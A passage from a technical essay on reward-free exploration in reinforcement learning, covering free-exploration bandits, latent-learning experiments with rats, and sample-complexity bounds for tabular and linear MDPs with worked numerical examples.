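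If the rewards are hidden in the first phase, the agent can pull the levers a billion times and end up with only a record of its own choices. There is only one state, so every pull returns the agent to that state, which it already knew. Its expected regret in the rewarded phase is still about 68.

An agent that explores without rewards can therefore benefit only from what it learns about the transitions. For example, suppose the same two levers are at the end of a 30-step combination lock, and the agent can pull one lever per episode. An agent that remembers what it has tried fails about 15 times before it gets through the lock, losing about 9 units of reward, and then loses about 68 more while it compares the levers. Pre-training without rewards prevents only the first loss. The same pre-training seems far more valuable when the comparison is an agent that explores at random and needs a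 billion episodes to get through the lock even once. The reported benefit of pre-training therefore depends heavily on how well the comparison agent explores.

The lock is also an exception to the argument by Jin and colleagues that learning the reward is typically not the bottleneck. One try is enough to learn where an action leads, but the rewards are noisy and nearly equal, so it takes many tries to tell them apart.

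### A budget of free rounds

Hou and colleagues work out what free exploration is worth when rewards are visible. Their agent chooses among $L$ actions for $T$ rounds, of which the first $T_{\text{FE}}$ are free, and its regret is

$$R = (T - T_{\text{FE}})\,\mu_1 - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=T_{\text{FE}}+1}^{T} \mu_{i_t}\Big]$$

where $\mu_1$ is the average payment of the best action and $i_t$ is the action in round $t$. With $T_{\text{FE}} = 0$ this is ordinary cumulative regret. With $T_{\text{FE}} = T-1$ only the last round counts, which gives simple regret. Their examples lie in between: engineers try several controllers on a robot in the laboratory before it starts making deliveries, or a company tests designs on a beta version before the public sees them.

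The interesting budgets are those that grow like $\ln T$. By the Lai and Robbins bound, each worse action needs on the order of $\ln T$ tries, so a budget that stays constant as $T$ grows makes no difference in the limit. A budget that grows faster than $\ln T$ makes the problem easy. The agent can spend it on *sequential halving*, which tries all remaining actions equally often, drops the worse half and repeats until one is left. It then uses the winner in every charged round. The expected loss is at most

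$$3\log_2 L \cdot \exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{T_{\text{FE}}}{8H_2\log_2 L}\Big)\cdot T\Delta_L, \qquad H_2 = \max_{i>1}\frac{i}{\Delta_i^2}$$

where the actions run from best to worst and $\Delta_i$ is the gap between action $i$ and the best. The factors before $T\Delta_L$ bound the probability of a wrong winner, and $T\Delta_L$ is the most a wrong winner can cost. For the two levers, $H_2$ is 200, and the bound falls below one unit of regret at about 20,000 free rounds. (This is cautious, since 2,000 were enough by the normal approximation.)

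Between these extremes, free rounds remove part of the regret. They do so without reducing the amount of evidence the agent needs. Hou and colleagues prove that over the whole run, free rounds included, the agent must still try action $i$ about

$$n_i = \frac{\ln T}{D(\mu_i, \mu_1)}$$

times, with $D$ as in the Lai and Robbins bound. The proof covers every *consistent* strategy, meaning one whose regret grows more slowly than any power of $T$ on every problem in the class. The free phase only lets the agent move those tries to a time when they cost nothing.

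Each free try of action $i$ therefore saves $\Delta_i$, until the agent has made $n_i$ of them. Further tries save nothing. An agent that somehow knew all the averages would start with the worst action, try it $n_L$ times, go on to the second worst, and continue until the budget ran out at some action $j$. Its saving, which Hou and colleagues call the *oracle saved regret*, is

$$\text{Save}^* = \sum_{i>j} \Delta_i n_i + \Delta_j\Big(T_{\text{FE}} - \sum_{i>j} n_i\Big)$$

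With the two levers and a million rounds, $n_2$ is 677 and each free try removes 0.1 units of regret. A budget of 400 free rounds removes 40 of the 68 units, and 677 free rounds remove the whole leading term, the part that grows with $\ln T$. A third lever that gives a reward with probability 0.3 would need only 75 tries, but each free one would remove 0.3 units. With 400 free rounds, the best plan would then be to use 75 on this lever and 325 on the middle one, which removes 55 of about 90 units.

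An agent should spend free rounds even on the actions that look worst, unless it is ready to commit to its winner for good. Methods for finding the best action, such as sequential halving, instead stop trying an action as soon as it is clearly worse than the rest. With a budget this small, the agent must keep checking its choice, so it would return to the neglected action and gather the missing evidence in the charged phase, when those trials count against it.

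A real agent doesn't know which action is worst. With two levers, it could pick one at random and spend its whole budget on it. It would then save half as much as the oracle on average, but half the time it would save nothing. Hou and colleagues rule this out by requiring an *$(\alpha,\beta)$-probably-saving* strategy, which saves at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the oracle's amount with probability at least $1 - O(T^{-\beta})$.

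Their method for the free phase, UFE, works in stages:

1. In stage $k$, try every action still in play equally often, until the estimates are accurate to about $d^{-k}$ for some constant $d > 1$.
2. Label an action bad if its average is at least $c\,d^{-k}$ below the highest, where $c$ is a constant above 2.
3. Keep trying each bad action until its total reaches $\frac{c^2}{(c-2)^2}\cdot\frac{\ln T}{D(\hat\mu_i,\hat\mu^*)}$, where $\hat\mu_i$ is its average so far and $\hat\mu^*$ is the highest. The first factor allows for errors in the estimates.
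4. Go on to the next stage with the remaining actions, and stop when the free rounds run out.

In the charged phase the agent runs KLUCB-H, a version of KL-UCB that starts from the counts and averages of the free phase. By then it has enough evidence against the bad actions that their optimistic scores seldom exceed that of the best one. The regret, divided by $\ln T$, is in the limit at most

$$\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{\Delta_i}{D(\mu_i,\mu_1)} \;-\; \alpha\,\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\text{Save}^*}{\ln T}$$

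for actions that pay 1 or 0. The first term is the regret without any free rounds.

How large $\alpha$ can be depends on the problem. Hou and colleagues calculate it for $L_g$ good actions with mean reward $1/2+\varepsilon$ and $L_b$ bad ones with mean reward $1/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is small and there are at least as many good actions as bad. Let $\gamma$ be the free budget divided by the total number of tries the bad actions need. While $\gamma$ is small, UFE has not yet separated the good actions from the bad, so only a share $L_b/L$ of its free rounds reduce regret. After that, every free round reduces regret by the full amount, and once $\gamma$ passes $1 + \frac{L_g}{L_b}(c+2)^2\beta$, almost no regret is left. They also prove a lower bound with three similar ranges. If the budget is too small, no strategy can meet the guarantee. In the middle range, any strategy must use a number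 of free rounds proportional to $\beta \ln T$ to confirm that the good actions are good. UFE comes close to this limit when $\beta$ is small.

But the guarantee is weak when $\beta$ is small. Since $c$ is above 2, the middle range exists only if $\beta$ is below 1/16. For such a $\beta$, the failure probability the theorem allows, $L\,T^{-\beta}$, is still above 0.8 with two levers and a million rounds, so the theorem is useful only for much longer runs than anyone is likely to need.

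The simulations are more encouraging. Hou and colleagues used ten actions, between 40,000 and 1.28 million rounds, and a free budget equal to 80% of the tries that the worse actions need. Running plain KL-UCB throughout and not counting the free rounds lowered the regret. Equal sampling in the free phase lowered it further, and UFE lowered it most. Equal sampling lost its advantage over KL-UCB on a problem where one action has a mean reward of 0.9, four have 0.85 and five have 0.1. Equal sampling tries each action about $257 \ln T$ times, although the five poor actions need only about $3 \ln T$ tries each and the four that are nearly as good as the best need $800 \ln T$ each.

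All of this assumes that payments follow the same distribution in both phases. In the robot example they may not, because a laboratory floor differs from a warehouse floor. Hou and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite Cheung and Lyu's result that earlier data stop helping when the shift is too large relative to the gap between the actions. The shift therefore first affects actions whose average payments are close to the best, which is also where a free phase can save the most regret. In the example with three levers, the lever that pays 0.5 accounts for 68 of the 90 units of regret.

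### What the setting is not

Several other settings separate learning from use, and it is easy to confuse them with free exploration.

In *offline* learning, the agent receives a fixed log of transitions and can't add to it. *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes offline pre-training from online pre-training, in which the agent interacts for a long period without a task reward. A robot exploring online can identify a room it has never entered and go there, while an offline learner is limited to what its data covers. Researchers don't always separate the two settings. For example, Chandrasekar and Machado define their problem in terms of $M$ steps of interaction, but their method learns from a fixed data set without rewards.

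A *warm start* is the bandit version of this. The agent begins with some earlier results but did not choose which actions they cover. *Explore-then-commit* methods have two phases and let the agent choose what to try, but regret counts from the first round.

Theorists also study *generative models*, simulators that return a sample transition for any state and action on request. With one, the agent can find out what happens beside the charging point without crossing the building. A 30-step lock takes 60 queries, one for each action in each state, and the agent can make them all at once. Barnea and colleagues proved that agents that have to start at the beginning need successive rounds of exploration, and a generative model removes that need. Free transitions are much less powerful, because the agent still has to reach a state before it can try an action there.

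*Curiosity bonuses* are intrinsic rewards, such as a reward for reaching states that the agent predicted badly. The survey by Xie and colleagues lists many formulas for them, and an agent in a pre-training phase can use one as its only reward. If a designer instead adds the bonus to a task reward, the agent has its task from the start and is usually charged for every step, including those it takes to get the bonus.

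### Rats in mazes

Psychologists used the two-phase protocol long before learning algorithms existed. Blodgett (1929) and then Tolman and Honzik (1930) let hungry rats run through a maze for days without food at the end. Tolman and Honzik used a maze with 14 choice points and three groups of rats. The first group found food at the end every day, the second never did, and the third found it only from the eleventh day. Until then, the third group took many more wrong turns than the first. Once food appeared, their errors fell almost immediately to about the first group's level. The rats had apparently learned the layout of the maze before they had any reason to show it, which psychologists call *latent learning*.

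The third group needed far fewer runs with food than the first, but about as many runs in total. So it learned faster only if we don't count the runs without food.

The first phase may also not have been free of reward. In the usual design, a run ended when the rat reached the place where food would later be, and the rat may well have found it rewarding to get out of the maze. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and found that many overstate the result. Recurring errors include claiming that these experiments prove unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement, and that Tolman's "cognitive map", a mental picture of the maze, is the only possible explanation.

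*Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) describes a later study by Karn and Munn. Some rats explored a maze until they reached the future food location, while others explored for the same length of time and left from wherever they were. Both groups then learned faster than rats that had not explored, but the first group did better than the second. Sutherland and Linggard first showed some rats a platform in the wrong place in a water maze. These rats initially took longer to find the right place than rats new to the maze, but soon became faster.

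Menezes and colleagues reproduced the main pattern in simulation, running 50 trials without reward and then 50 with it. Their agent learns a *successor representation*, an estimate of how often each state will follow from each choice. The estimate reflects the paths the agent took while exploring, so exploration that ended at the future goal prepared the agent better than exploration that was random or aimed at the wrong place.

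Part of the benefit came from experimenters who already knew where the food would be and arranged the first phase accordingly, which weakens the parallel with an agent that has no task yet. Untargeted exploration also helped Karn and Munn's rats, but less.

### The argument in four premises

The case for cheap exploration before a reward is known is an argument about the inequality above, with one more term for accidents. Pre-training is worthwhile if

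$$c_0M + \text{damage} < K\,c_1\,(N_0 - N)$$

and there are four premises behind the claim that this often holds.

1. **Unrewarded interaction is much cheaper than rewarded interaction** ($c_0$ is far below $c_1$). Xie and colleagues give one reason to believe this, which is that designing a reward function is usually costly and takes expert knowledge. If a person has to score each outcome, the saving is obvious. But a robot's wheels wear out at the same rate whether or not anybody is keeping score. In a video game the score comes with every frame at no extra cost, so the Atari experiments simply stipulate this premise by hiding it. They can't provide evidence for it.

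2. **A feasible amount of it prepares the agent for the tasks that matter** ($M$ is within reach, and the exploration covers the right things). A low price per step is no use if the agent needs a billion years of steps. In a bandit with hidden payments the premise fails outright, however cheap the pulls are. It is easier to satisfy if somebody knows roughly what the tasks will be, as the experimenters with the rats did.

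3. **The agent can use what it has learned after few rewarded steps** ($N$ is far below $N_0$). One way is to go back through the stored transitions and work out what reward each would have earned. Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, object that this requires a reward function that somebody can evaluate on old data. Often the agent finds out about the reward only by reaching the goal. A log of every cell in the building doesn't reveal which one has the charging point, and the robot has to go and look.

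4. **Exploring does no serious damage.** This is separate from the first premise because damage need not be proportional to the number of steps. A robot may cost almost nothing to run for a month of exploration and still fall down the stairs on the second day. An agent without a reward is also poorly placed to avoid this, since nothing in its data marks the bottom of the stairs as a bad place to be. If it seeks out states it has not seen before, the fall may even look attractive.

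## How much exploration prepares an agent for any reward

The second premise is that a feasible amount of exploration prepares the agent for the tasks that matter. Theorists have worked out how much exploration is needed in environments small enough to list every state. In the problem they study, *reward-free exploration*, the agent runs episodes without seeing any reward and logs its transitions. Somebody then chooses a reward function, and the agent must compute a good policy from the log alone.

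Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, require a single log that works for every possible reward function. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the same log must yield, for each one, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. They try to achieve this in as few exploration episodes as possible. The number of episodes matters even if exploration is free, because it measures how long the free phase has to be. Multiplied by the horizon, it is the $M$ in the inequality of the previous section.

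### States the agent can ignore

An agent can't learn much about a state it can hardly ever reach. Jin and colleagues therefore call a state $\delta$-*significant* at step $h$ if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least $\delta$. (This $\delta$ is a threshold for states, not the failure probability above.) In their toy example, even the better of two actions leads to one state only once in a million episodes, and neither action leads to a second state. With a threshold of $10^{-5}$, the agent can ignore both states.

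The threshold $\delta$ depends on the desired accuracy $\varepsilon$. At each step, a policy is in an insignificant state with probability at most $S\delta$, and misjudging what follows adds an error of at most $H$. Over $H$ steps, the total error is at most $SH^2\delta$. Jin and colleagues set $\delta = \varepsilon/(2SH^2)$, which limits this error to $\varepsilon/2$. For 100 states, a horizon of 10 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the threshold is five in a million.

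Significance and the guarantee both depend on where episodes start and how long they last. If the robot from the two rooms has explored only from its corner, good performance is not guaranteed on a task that starts somewhere else.

### From exploration to a policy

The algorithm of Jin and colleagues has four steps, two of them before the reward appears.

1. **Learn to reach each state.** For every state $s$ and step $h$, the agent gives itself a reward of 1 for being in $s$ at step $h$ and 0 for everything else. The best policy for this reward is the one most likely to reach $s$ at that step. The agent looks for it with an ordinary learning algorithm, EULER, which it runs for $N_0$ episodes. It keeps all $N_0$ policies that EULER used, and changes each one so that it picks a random action on arriving in $s$ at step $h$.
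2. **Collect the log.** The agent now has a pool of $S \times H \times N_0$ policies. It draws one at random for each of $N$ further episodes and records the transitions.
3. **Estimate the transition probabilities.** The estimate $\hat P_h(s' \mid s,a)$ is the share of visits to $s$ at step $h$, followed by action $a$, that led to $s'$.
4. **Plan.** When somebody supplies a reward function, the agent treats the estimates as the real environment and computes a policy, for instance by dynamic programming.

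The choice of EULER matters for states that are significant but hard to reach. Suppose the best policy reaches a state in one episode out of 1,000. An algorithm whose policies are within 0.001 of the best might never reach it, so the error has to be small relative to 0.001. If $\lambda$ is the highest probability with which any policy reaches the state, EULER's error is about $\sqrt{SAH\lambda/N_0}$, plus a term that shrinks faster. The error falls below $\lambda/2$ after about $4SAH/\lambda$ episodes. Without the factor $\lambda$ under the root, reaching that error would take about $4SAH/\lambda^2$ episodes, a thousand times as many in this example.

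The result is a guarantee of coverage. Let $\mu_h(s,a)$ be the probability that an episode in the log is in state $s$ at step $h$ and continues with action $a$. For every significant state, every action and every policy $\pi$,

$$\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)} \le 2SAH$$

The bound is the product of three factors. The policies that EULER found for a state reach it at least half as often as the best policy would, which gives the factor of 2. They choose each action there with probability $1/A$, and the agent uses one of the policies for this state and step in one episode out of $SH$, which gives the factors $A$ and $SH$. With 100 states, 4 actions and a horizon of 10, the product is 8,000. So if some policy could take a certain action in a certain state in every episode, the log contains that transition in at least one episode out of 8,000.

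### Why coverage is enough for every reward

The agent will judge policies by their values in the estimated environment, so these must be close to the true ones. The gap between the two is a sum over steps:

$$\hat V^\pi - V^\pi = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a} d_h^\pi(s,a) \sum_{s'} \big[\hat P_h(s' \mid s,a) - P_h(s' \mid s,a)\big]\, \hat V^\pi_{h+1}(s')$$

Each term multiplies how often the policy takes an action in a state by the agent's error in predicting the next state. Coverage keeps this product small because a policy can't spend much time in states that rarely appear in the log.

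The misjudgment itself depends on the reward. After $n$ visits, the agent's estimate of the expected future value is off by about $H/\sqrt{n}$ if the future values are fixed in advance, since overestimates and underestimates of the $S$ probabilities mostly cancel. But somebody who chooses the reward after seeing the log could put it on exactly those next states whose probabilities the agent has overestimated. The errors then add up, and the total can reach about $H\sqrt{S/n}$. Combined with the coverage guarantee, this limits the error to about

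$$\sqrt{\frac{H^5S^2A}{N}} + SH^2\delta$$

for every policy and every reward function. One factor of $S$ comes from having to spread the visits over all states, and the other from having to be right about every possible set of future values.

If every policy's estimated value is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, the policy with the highest estimate is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best policy, or $3\varepsilon$ if planning adds an error of up to $\varepsilon$. The bound does not depend on the reward, so it holds even if an adversary picks the reward.

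In total, the algorithm needs on the order of $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2 + S^4AH^7/\varepsilon$ episodes, where the second term is for learning to reach each state. In the example with 100 states, collecting the log takes 400 billion episodes and learning to reach each state takes 40 quadrillion. Like all the estimates in this section, these figures leave out constants and logarithms. Two older methods also give coverage, but they take many episodes. Jin and colleagues calculate that R-MAX with all rewards in familiar states set to zero takes about $H^{11}S^2A/\varepsilon^3$ episodes, and that maximum-entropy exploration takes a number that grows with $S^5$.

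Kaufmann and colleagues found a much simpler method, RF-UCRL, that doesn't learn to reach each state separately. The agent keeps an upper bound on how wrong its value estimates could be for any policy and any reward:

$$E_h(s,a) = \min\Big\{H-h,\ (H-h)\sqrt{\frac{2\beta}{n_h(s,a)}} + \sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_b E_{h+1}(s',b)\Big\}$$

Here $n_h(s,a)$ is the number of visits so far, and $\beta$ is a confidence term that grows with the number of states. An action the agent has never tried gets the largest possible error, and this error carries back to the states that lead there. In every state, the agent takes the action with the highest $E$, which is optimism under uncertainty with the possible error in place of the reward. The agent stops when the error at the start of the episode is at most $\varepsilon/2$, so it can finish early in an easy environment.

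Kaufmann and colleagues prove that about $(SAH^4/\varepsilon^2)(\log(1/\delta) + S)$ episodes are enough, where $\delta$ is the failure probability. That is about 40 billion episodes in the example. Lowering the failure probability from one in ten to one in a million adds little to this, because the logarithm rises only from 2.3 to 13.8, while $S$ is 100. The algorithm is Fiechter's 1994 algorithm for a single reward, with small changes that make it work for all rewards. Ménard and colleagues removed another factor of $H$ in 2021, which reduces the number of episodes in the example to 4 billion.

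### A state with a hundred exits

No algorithm can do much better than that in the worst case. The difficulty appears in an environment where the first action takes the agent to one of 100 states and the agent stays there. Each action favors half of the states, reaching each of those with probability 1.1% and each of the others with probability 0.9%. After the exploration phase, 50 of the states are given a reward of 1. An action that favors those 50 earns 0.55 on average, and an action that favors the other 50 earns 0.45.

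If the agent knows the 50 rewarded states in advance, it only has to count how often each action leads to one of them. About 100 tries per action are enough, since the difference between a probability of 0.45 and one of 0.55 is then twice the standard error. If it doesn't know them, it has to find out which states each action favors. After 10,000 tries of an action, it has seen each state about 100 times, give or take 10, which is just enough to tell an expected count of 110 from one of 90. So it needs 100 times as many tries, because it has to estimate the probability of each of the 100 states.

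The agent doesn't have to be right about every state, so the actual proof needs more care. Jin and colleagues construct a family of reward functions whose size is exponential in the number of successor states $n$. Anyone who knew a near-optimal policy for each of these rewards could work out which pattern of probabilities each action has, which is roughly $n$ bits of information per action. But the patterns are so alike that one try reveals only about $\varepsilon^2$ bits, so the agent needs on the order of $nA/\varepsilon^2$ tries. Most earlier lower bounds contain a factor of $S$ because the agent has to learn what happens in $S$ different states. Here the agent has to learn about only one state, and the factor comes from the number of successor states.

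Jin and colleagues get the second factor of $S$ by putting a copy of this construction at each leaf of a binary tree. The agent knows the way to every leaf but can visit only one per episode. Each reward function gives a reward of 1 for reaching a particular leaf, so a good policy must go there and then choose well. The states after the leaf give reward on every remaining step, so a small mistake can lose up to $H$ times as much reward, and the agent needs an accuracy of $\varepsilon/H$ instead of $\varepsilon$. The lower bound becomes $S^2AH^2/\varepsilon^2$.

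This left a gap of one factor of $H$ to the best algorithm, which Ridel and Cohen closed in February 2026 in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*. In their version, the agent may wait at the root of the tree before it sets off, and the transition probabilities at each leaf depend on when it arrives. Each leaf now hides a separate puzzle for each of about $H/4$ arrival times, and an episode can give information about only one of them. The rewards pay the agent for waiting until a particular step and then going to a particular leaf. The result is a lower bound of order

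$$\frac{S^2AH^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

This matches the upper bound for the algorithm of Ménard and colleagues, so the worst case is now known up to logarithmic factors. With a known reward, the corresponding figure is $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$, so not knowing the reward multiplies the figure by $S$. If the transition probabilities stay the same throughout the episode, both figures shrink by a factor of $H$, so their ratio is still $S$.

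Ordinary environments may require much less exploration than the lower bound implies, because the bound relies on actions that can lead to a large share of all states. Each of the robot's moves has at most four outcomes, so we need to estimate only about four probabilities per action from its log, rather than 51. Preparing for any reward should then increase the exploration needed by a factor closer to 4 than to 51.

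### A single policy that covers everything

Jin and colleagues use a large pool of policies to cover the environment. Ridel and Cohen show with a short argument from convex optimization that one policy can do it. Among all occupancies that some policy can produce, take the one, $\mu^*$, that maximizes

$$\sum_{s,a,h} \log \mu_h(s,a)$$

The logarithm drops without limit as its argument approaches zero, so the maximum can't neglect any combination of state, action and step that the agent is able to reach. Now shift $\mu^*$ slightly towards the occupancy of any other policy $\pi$. This is always possible, because a mixture of two occupancies is again the occupancy of some policy. The sum changes at the rate $\sum (d_h^\pi - \mu_h^*)/\mu_h^*$, which can't be positive at a maximum. Since the sum has $SAH$ terms,

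$$\sum_{s,a,h} \frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_h^*(s,a)} \le SAH \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

In the earlier guarantee each ratio could be as large as $2SAH$. Here all of them together are at most $SAH$.

A small example shows how the criterion treats states that are hard to reach. In an episode of two steps, a safe action always leads to room X. A risky action leads to room Y once in a thousand times and otherwise to X. Each room has two actions. The policy that maximizes the criterion takes the risky action about three quarters of the time and chooses evenly between the actions in each room. The small chance of reaching Y makes almost no difference to this answer, because if $q$ is the probability of taking the risky action, $\log(0.001q)$ is $\log q$ plus a constant. Whether a policy always takes the safe action or always the risky one, its ratios add up to about 6, the number of combinations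 of state, action and step.

The total reward in an episode lies between 0 and $H$, so its variance is at most $H^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error for one reward after $N$ episodes is at most about $\sqrt{H^2}\cdot\sqrt{SAH/N}$. This falls to $\varepsilon$ when $N$ is about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$. To cover every reward, the agent again needs $S$ times as many episodes.

The agent can't compute $\mu^*$ directly because it doesn't know the transition probabilities. Ridel and Cohen's algorithm approaches it by giving the agent a reward of $1/(c + n_h(s,a))$ for each visit, where $c$ is a constant. The derivative of $\log\mu$ is $1/\mu$, so this reward pushes the policy in roughly the right direction, towards the state-action pairs the agent has visited least. A single learning algorithm adjusts the policy after each episode, and the average of all the policies becomes the exploring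 policy. Because the agent reuses its data instead of starting again for each state, this preparation takes about $S^2AH^4/\varepsilon$ episodes. In the example that is 4 billion, compared with 40 quadrillion for Jin and colleagues' algorithm.

### When the reward comes from a list

Few people will want a policy for every possible reward. In *reward-agnostic exploration*, the agent sees no rewards during exploration, but the later reward comes from a limited class that someone fixed beforehand, without looking at the log. Ridel and Cohen allow a class whose size is polynomial in $S$, $A$ and $H$. Because nobody can tailor the reward to the errors in the log, those errors mostly cancel. The agent only has to allow for bad luck on one of the rewards in the class. With $K$ rewards, this multiplies the number of episodes by about $\log K$ instead of $S$.

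Jin and colleagues had asked in 2020 whether fixing the reward in advance, but hiding it, would save the factor of $S$. It does, for small enough $\varepsilon$. Ridel and Cohen's algorithm needs about

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{S^2AH^4}{\varepsilon}$$

episodes. The first term is as good as for a single known reward. The second pays for finding the exploring policy, and it still contains $S^2$.

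### The cost for a hundred states

Take again 100 states, 4 actions, a horizon of 10 and an accuracy of 0.1, which is 1% of the highest possible total reward. Learning one task with a known reward takes

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2} = \frac{100 \times 4 \times 1{,}000}{0.01} = 40 \text{ million episodes}$$

and preparing for any reward takes $S$ times as many, 4 billion. If an agent would otherwise learn each task from scratch, the exploration phase breaks even at about 100 tasks. Steier gives the same rule, that reward-free exploration pays off once the number of separate tasks exceeds about $S$.

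That rule assumes that all steps cost the same. With the step costs from the previous section, and leaving out damage, exploration is worthwhile if $c_0\,S < K\,c_1$. In this example, a single task is enough to break even if an unrewarded step costs 1% as much as a rewarded one. With 10,000 states, an unrewarded step would have to cost 0.01% as much to break even after one task. The first two premises therefore depend on each other, because the larger the environment is, the less each unrewarded step has to cost.

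The reward-agnostic algorithm doesn't help at this accuracy. Its first term is 40 million episodes, but its second is 4 billion, which uses up the entire saving. The picture changes as $\varepsilon$ gets smaller:

| Accuracy $\varepsilon$ | One known reward | Hidden reward from a limited class | Any reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 million | 4.04 billion | 4 billion |
| 0.01 | 4 billion | 44 billion | 400 billion |
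| 0.001 | 400 billion | 800 billion | 40 trillion |
| 0.0001 | 40 trillion | 44 trillion | 4 quadrillion |

The saving begins once $\varepsilon$ is below about $1/H$, but it approaches the full factor of $S$ only when $\varepsilon$ is below about $1/(SH)$, which is 0.001 here. That is one part in 10,000 of the highest possible reward, and few applications need such precision. However, the second term comes from the best known algorithm, and nobody has shown that it is unavoidable.

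The second term disappears if the agent knows the possible rewards while it explores. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) studies an agent that knows $K$ reward functions from the start and has to find a good policy for each. The agent keeps one table of transition estimates for all tasks. In each episode, it draws a task at random and follows the policy that looks best for that task under optimistic assumptions. From time to time, it compares an optimistic and a conservative estimate of its performance on each task, then draws the tasks with the widest gaps more often. This takes about $SAH^3\log K/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

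For 100 tasks, that comes to about 184 million episodes, compared with 4 billion either for learning the tasks one by one or for preparing for any reward. So the break-even point of 100 tasks holds only for an agent that discards its data after each task. If the tasks are known in advance, exploring for any reward needs fewer episodes only when $\log K$ is larger than $S$, which for 100 states means more than $10^{43}$ tasks. The case for reward-free exploration therefore depends on tasks that nobody can list yet. Even then, an agent that meets its tasks one at a time could keep its old transitions, and would probably need fewer than 40 million new episodes for each of many later tasks.

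An exploration phase of 4 billion episodes consists of 40 billion transitions, 160 times as many as Hansen and colleagues used for pre-training on Atari games. A simulator that runs a million steps per second would finish in about 11 hours, but a robot that takes one step per second would need nearly 1,300 years.

The ratios in this calculation are more reliable than the absolute numbers, which could be far off in either direction. They could be too low because they leave out the constants and logarithms in the proven guarantees. Chen and Zhang's guarantee includes the fourth power of a logarithm, which alone is about 40,000 for 100 tasks and a failure probability of 0.1. The numbers could also be too high, because the guarantees have to hold in the worst environment of a given size, and most environments are easier.

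In experiments, Chen and Zhang's method needed far fewer episodes than the formula gives. They generated random environments with 10 states, 5 actions and a horizon of 6, and measured the error on whichever task the agent had learned worst. Their method brought the average of this error down to 0.1 after about 1,240 episodes with 4 tasks, and after about 3,150 with 128 tasks. Without its extra logarithms, the formula gives 1.5 million and 5.2 million. They also ran Jin and colleagues' reward-free algorithm, whose formula gives more than 100 billion episodes for this case. On a set of 16 tasks, Jin and colleagues' algorithm had a lower average error than Chen and Zhang's method at 8,192 and at 32,768 episodes.

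In these environments, every action can lead to any state, so even an agent that acts at random soon visits every state. The results therefore provide little evidence about environments where some states are hard to reach, such as buildings with narrow doorways or combination locks. They do suggest that a few thousand episodes of exploration can be enough when the states are few and easy to reach.

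All of these methods keep a separate count for every state, action and step. If the robot has a camera instead of a map, it may never see exactly the same image twice, and nearly all of its counts will stay at one.

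## Environments too large to visit state by state

A robot with a camera needs some way to apply what it has learned from past images to new ones. The usual tool is a *feature map*, a function $\phi(s,a)$ that describes each state and action by a list of $d$ numbers. A designer supplies this function before exploration starts, either writing it by hand or using a pretrained neural network. An agent can prepare for any reward in a polynomial number of episodes if the features capture where actions lead, but it may need exponentially many if they capture only how good actions are.

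### Features that describe transitions

In a *linear Markov decision process*, or linear MDP, the transition probabilities and the rewards are both linear in the features:

$$P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \mu_h(s'), \qquad r_h(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \theta_h$$

The agent knows $\phi$ but not $\mu_h$ or $\theta_h$. If the features are non-negative and add up to 1, each state-action pair is a blend of $d$ types, each with its own distribution over next states. Suppose two of the types are driving towards a doorway and driving towards a wall. A move from a blurry image might be 70% the first and 30% the second, and an agent that has learned the distributions for both types can predict where the move leads even if the image is new. An environment with listed states is the special case in which every state-action pair is its own type, so $d = SA$.

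Planning becomes easier too. Whatever values $V(s')$ a task gives to the next states, their expected value after an action is

$$\sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') = \phi(s,a)^\top w, \qquad w = \sum_{s'} \mu_h(s')\,V(s')$$

The agent therefore has to estimate only the $d$ numbers in $w$, which it can do by linear regression on its log.

### Uncertainty as a reward

Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, let the agent reward itself for going where its predictions are uncertain. For each step $h$, the agent keeps a matrix that sums up the features it has met so far, and computes

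$$\Lambda_h = I + \sum_{\tau} x_\tau x_\tau^\top, \qquad u_h(s,a) = \min\Big\{\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\ H\Big\}$$

where $x_\tau$ is the feature vector that the agent met at step $h$ of past episode $\tau$, and $\beta$ is about $dH$. With listed states, the square root is simply $1/\sqrt{1+n}$ after $n$ visits. In general, it measures how far a feature vector points in directions that the log has not covered. Take two features, and suppose that the agent has met the vector $(1,0)$ 99 times and nothing else. The square root is 0.1 for any new image with features $(1,0)$, 1 for $(0,1)$, and about 0.8 for $(0.6, 0.8)$.

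The agent's reward is $u_h/H$, which always lies between 0 and 1. Before each episode, the agent works backwards from the last step, predicts future values by regression, adds $u_h$ once more for optimism, and follows the policy that looks best. If some policy could still reach uncertain places often, the agent would go there and the uncertainty would shrink. Wang and colleagues prove that after $K$ episodes no policy can expect to collect more than about $\sqrt{d^3H^4/K}$ of this reward. When somebody supplies a real reward function, the agent plans with the same regression, and its policy loses at most $H$ times that amount. Setting the loss equal to $\varepsilon$ gives

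$$K \approx \frac{d^3H^6}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The number of states does not appear, and the same log serves every reward that is linear in the features.

For 10 features, a horizon of 10 and an accuracy of 0.1, the formula gives 100 billion episodes, again without constants and logarithms. The best bound for listed states gives the same number for 500 states with 4 actions each. Under these bounds, using features doesn't reduce the number of episodes needed in a small building, but it helps when the robot has a camera and the number of possible images is enormous.

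### Why hiding the reward adds no factor of $d$

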